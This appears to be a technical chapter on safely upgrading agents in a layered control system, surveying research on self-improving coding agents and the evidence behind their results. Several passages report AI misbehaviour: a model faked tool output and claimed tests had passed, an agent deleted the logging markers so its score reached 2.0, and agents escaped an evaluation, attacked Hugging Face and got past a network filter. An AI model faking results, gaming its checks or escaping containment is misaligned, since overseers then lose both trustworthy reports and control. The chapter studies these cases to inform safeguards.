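Some changes affect several levels at once. If the planner starts sending a new type of command before A can handle it, A will fail even though the two new versions work together. The planner should therefore install A's new version first. That version must accept both the old commands and the new one, as Shen and Bazzi require of a backward-compatible update. The controller then replaces the planner. If the planner no longer needs an old command, it must stop sending that command before A drops the code that handles it.

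Changes to a limit follow a similar rule. Higher levels adopt a looser limit first and a tighter one last. When a new power supply raises the site limit from 100 to 120 kW, the supply must be working before the controller changes its axiom. The controller then gives the planner a larger allowance, and the planner gives the workers larger contracts. If the limit falls to 90 kW, the workers must reduce their draw first, and the higher levels can rely on the lower limit only after the workers have confirmed it.

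During such a change, the facility runs a mixture of old and new versions. With three levels, each old or new, there are eight combinations. If the levels always change in the same order, only four can occur: all old, one new, two new and all new. The supervisors then have to verify the two mixed combinations as well as the final one. *Early Identification of Incompatibilities in Multi-component Upgrades* (McCamant and Ernst, 2004) describes a technique that checks an upgrade against the particular system that will receive it and reports possible problems before anyone installs the new component.

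Replacing a supervisor needs special care because its state includes promises to other agents. Suppose the planner has given A the permit to draw 55 kW, and the controller then installs a new planner with an empty list of permits. When B asks for a permit, the new planner finds none on its list and grants the request. The total reaches 110 kW, even though each planner followed the rule that only one worker may hold the permit. The state mapping therefore has to carry over every outstanding permit, approval and contract, and the share of the error budget that the old planner has used. If the new planner can't recover this record, it should assume that A still holds the permit until A confirms that it has slowed down.

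## How self-improving coding agents test their changes

Researchers who have built self-improving agents let a program edit its own code, run the new version on test tasks, and use the scores to choose which versions to develop further. They don't require a proof that a change is an improvement.

Most of these systems also avoid replacing a program while it is running. They test each new version on benchmark tasks in an isolated environment, where it serves no customers, and keep the version that wrote the change. A bad change then wastes only the time spent making and testing it. The planner could do the same by running worker A's upgrade on recorded jobs while the old version handles real ones.

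### An archive of agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a single coding agent. It consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model instructions and lets it run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this code, including the parts it uses to make further changes. The language model stays fixed, as do the tests and the procedure that chooses which agents to develop. The Darwin machine repeats four steps:

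1. The system picks a parent at random from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores or few working children have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system gives the new agent 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the main benchmark, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
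4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

In the main experiment, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A gate that required every change to raise the score would have rejected those two changes and prevented everything built on them.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source Python projects. The second, Polyglot, has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The original agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14.0% of the Polyglot tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the best agents from four versions of the system, after the full version had produced 80 new agents.

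| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always develops the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores are old. The agents in the SWE-bench experiment ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate code around them on such benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified's reliability is also disputed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

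Even with perfect tests, the evidence for any single change would be weak because the system used at most 200 tasks per agent. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, confirming a 10-point improvement at an error rate of 0.001 takes about 3,400. The system also reused the same tasks for every agent, so the top agent's score probably includes some luck.

Luck can't explain the whole gain, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the original. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. The best agent from the Polyglot run did less well in a similar test, beating the original by only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two other language models.

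### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin machine to correct a fault in its language model. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's results without running the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding imitations and using real tools.

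One agent reached 1.67 by getting better at detecting false tool calls and removing them from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, which left the test with nothing to detect and the problem unsolved. It did this even though it had been instructed not to change the markers and couldn't read the functions that calculated the score.

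Hiding those functions helped somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could read them. But the test still depended on a log the agent itself produced. Worker A's job counter has the same weakness, and a meter outside A would be harder to defeat.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding is also good at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by comparing the scores used to select parents with the best score among each parent's descendants. For the Darwin machine and a similar system called SICA, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so a high score only weakly predicts good descendants.

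The Huxley machine judges a potential parent by its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The quantity of interest is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends. The machine can't know this in advance, so it uses an estimate:

estimate for agent a = tests passed by a's clade / tests taken by a's clade

For example, suppose agent X passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 12 of 60 each. Together they pass 54 of 180, so X's clade estimate is 30%. Agent Y passes 24 of 60, but its two children pass 33 of 60 each, so Y's clade estimate is 90 of 180, or 50%. The Huxley machine would usually choose Y as the next parent, even though X itself scored higher. When the researchers gave more weight to estimates based on more tests, the clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot.

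In the Huxley machine, agents can still rewrite only their own code and are still evaluated on benchmark tests, but the system allocates those tests differently. The Darwin machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. After every task, the Huxley machine either tests an existing agent once more or creates a new one. It creates new agents more slowly as the search goes on, with roughly 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

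Wang and colleagues also prove that a machine that knew the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so earlier events don't affect later results.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.
- Proofs cost nothing.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a system that keeps running. A serves customers throughout the search, so the performance of its earlier versions matters too. Its results also depend on what B is doing at the time, and verification uses computing power that A could use for jobs.

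With the same starting agent and 800 tests, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (56.7%). The Darwin machine solved 32 (53.3%) and SICA solved 30 (50.0%), so the differences could easily be chance. The difference in computing is clearer, since the Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine used 1,231.

In a longer run, the Huxley machine raised its starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested both versions on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that were not among those 500. The improved agent solved 40.1% and the original 34.8%. The human-designed SWE-agent, using the same language model, solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the improved agent.

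### Rewriting the agent that writes the changes

The Darwin machine uses a fixed procedure to turn an agent's test records into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the method of choosing parents stay fixed.

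These two roles resemble the worker and the planner, but they belong to one program. The meta-agent can rewrite itself without approval from any higher level, whereas the planner would need the controller's approval. In this respect, a hyperagent is closer to a single Gödel machine than to a hierarchy. The researchers point out that adding a fixed supervisor for the meta-agent would only move the limit up one level.

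The editable meta-agent makes it possible to improve at tasks other than coding. A system that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code, which is how it improves itself. The researchers tried two such tasks together: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

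On new papers, the best agents predicted 71% of decisions correctly, compared with 59% for a version of the Darwin machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand. The difference was not statistically significant. The original agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to format them.

The most informative experiment tested whether the meta-agents had become better at improving other agents. The researchers took hyperagents from the first two tasks and used them to develop agents for a third task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They held each meta-agent fixed, let it make 50 changes, and measured the best resulting agent's gain in accuracy.

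| Starting task agent | Meta-agent | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| From the earlier tasks | Original | 10 points |
| Original | From the earlier tasks | 62 points |
| From the earlier tasks | From the earlier tasks | 63 points |

The later meta-agents were clearly better at producing improvements, and they kept useful practices from the earlier runs, where they had written code to track scores across generations and taken notes on which changes worked. In one note, a meta-agent recorded that an overcorrected agent was accepting 94% of papers and proposed a stricter rule.

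It is less clear how much better the meta-agents had become, because the original grading agent also scored zero due to its output format. A meta-agent that had learned to fix the format would gain many points from that one change. The gain was much smaller when the researchers started with an existing grading program that worked. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1% after 200 changes. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their system's improvement accelerates.

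### Replacing the judge

A fixed test becomes less useful once agents pass nearly all of it or learn to exploit its faults. Some work, such as writing research papers, has no automatic test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators improve along with the agents they judge.

In each phase of the search, the same evaluator judges all the agents while the system develops possible replacements for it. At the end of the phase, the system compares the evaluators on a fixed set of trusted examples, such as proofs graded by human experts. A replacement takes over only if it scores higher than the current evaluator.

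The system compares cautious estimates of accuracy, so a few lucky answers are not enough to win. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of the probability distribution for an evaluator's true accuracy, given its results. An evaluator that judged three out of three examples correctly would get about 47%, while one that judged 45 out of 60 correctly would get about 65%.

Errors in the estimates can still let a worse evaluator take over. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score Q on the trusted examples, then

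Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With estimates accurate to 3 percentage points, the new evaluator could be up to 6 points worse than the old one.

After replacing an evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and keeps the others. When the controller gives the planner a new gate, the planner could likewise discard the old gate's verdicts and keep the meter readings. Erasing scores creates extra work, so the phases get longer as the search proceeds. If each phase ends after twice as many tests as the last, a search with 1,000 tests repeats at most 2,000 judgements in total, compared with about 500,000 if it rechecked all earlier results after every test.

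On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues developed a code reviewer alongside the coding agent. The benchmark's own tests still evaluated the coding agent, and the reviewer provided a second assessment. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of the tasks held back for the final test. A version of the Huxley machine with fixed evaluators reached 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort.

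Results on work without an automatic test are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by the fixed-evaluator system. With similar compute, the Red Queen system still reached 38.8%. But no humans reviewed the papers, and one of the four AI reviewers came from the Red Queen search. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%.

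On mathematical proofs, the Red Queen system averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a program designed by people. However, it earned full marks on fewer proofs than the human-designed program (48.3% versus 55.0%). Without the grader from its own search, it averaged 4.03, slightly below the human-designed program's 4.08.

The Red Queen machine also corrected a bias in its evaluators. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, though it was less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer.

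Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to a controller that replaces the planner's gate. The trusted examples act as a fixed top level, because neither the agents nor the evaluators can change them. They can prevent the slow decline that a narrow test allows, but only for faults that appear in the examples. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and the reviewer shared. This made the search efficient, but a fault in shared code could spoil both the work and the review, so the planner should avoid sharing code in this way.

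### When a proof checker judges the work

A system can use proofs to check its output even if it has no proofs about changes to itself. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) studies a program that writes proofs in Lean and verified code in Verus. A proof checker evaluates each result. An outer agent rewrites the program's workflow, such as how it searches for useful theorems and how often it retries, but leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Whether each change stays depends on how the program performs on development tasks.

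As long as the workflow can't alter the checker or the statement to be proved, a bad change can only reduce the number of proofs it produces. Jiang and colleagues examined 134 attempts to improve the Lean workflow. In 86 of them, the agent applied a quick fix without explaining how the workflow had caused the failure. Of the 51 quick fixes with test results, 20 lowered the success rate, though the average effect was a gain of 8.7 points.

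Quick fixes can bring back problems that earlier fixes solved. In one example, a proof failed because the workflow hadn't retrieved a necessary theorem, so the agent increased the number of theorems retrieved to 20. This made the text too long for the model, so the agent reduced the number to 15, which left out the theorem again. It then tried 18, but the text was again too long. The underlying problem was that the search ranked relevant theorems too low.

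Jiang and colleagues therefore built a version that looks for repeated failures, reversed changes and results that contradict the agent's predictions. When it finds one of these, it proposes an explanation and tests it before changing the workflow. The table gives average success rates on problems held back for the final test, after three runs of 24 hours each.

| Workflow | Lean proofs | Verified code in Verus |
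|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| Improved by ordinary changes | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| Improved by investigating causes | 71.2% | 59.2% |

The test sets had only 48 and 46 problems, but the differences are large. Testing the explanations was important. When the agent could propose explanations but not test them, the success rate fell by 7.8 points for Lean and 26.2 for Verus.

### Changing code during a task

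Some agents change themselves while they work. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools as it solves a software problem. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory while the program runs.

A change can therefore take effect before anyone has checked it, and if a new tool works poorly, the agent finds out while using it on its current task. That may be acceptable for a software fix that someone will review later, but it would be a bad way to change A's power limiter.

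### How strong the published evidence is

A higher final score doesn't show that a system has become better at improving itself. The system might have made many attempts and kept one that scored well by luck, or a fixed method of improvement might have done just as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how often researchers report the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. They read 114 studies from a search that ended in October 2026, including 90 that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving.

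| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | New tasks, and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one used during development |
| Improvements accumulate | Scores on a fixed set of new tasks after each round |
| The process works repeatedly | At least two independent runs of the whole process |
| The system has become better at improving | Earlier and later improvers start from the same program with the same budget |
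| These gains are themselves growing | Several comparisons of the previous kind, with rising gains and the total cost |

Of the 90 studies, 90% tested the final system on something beyond the development tasks, including some that did not clearly separate these tests from the development tasks. Only 60% used tasks that played no part in selecting changes, and 22% tested the results of at least two full runs. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only 4 gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget.

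A human reader checked these counts by independently coding a random sample, in which 45% of the self-improvement studies used properly separated tasks and 14% tested repeated runs. Both figures are lower than in the full set, but the pattern is the same. The counts cover only what researchers reported, and some may have run tests they did not publish. The papers also come from a single archive and may not represent the internal work of AI companies.

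Chen and colleagues also describe cases in which the development score did not match the real result. In one study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for.

By these criteria, there is good evidence that the Darwin machine produces a better final system and some evidence that the result is repeatable. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The Darwin machine also outperforms the version in which the original agent writes every change, but this doesn't establish that its later agents are better at making improvements, because the agents being improved also differ after the first few rounds. The hyperagent experiment with exchanged meta-agents comes much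 closer to isolating that ability, since it starts both meta-agents from the same task agent and allows each 50 changes.

The planner could run the same test before accepting a change to the part of A that writes upgrades. It would give the old and new versions of that part identical copies of A and equal computing time, then compare how well the upgraded copies do new jobs. This takes longer than testing one upgrade, but showing that A has improved is only weak evidence that its next upgrades will be better too.

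### When developers stopped their agents

All these tests rely on the new version staying inside its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had to stop its agents because it could no longer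 vouch for them and had no verified version to take over their work.
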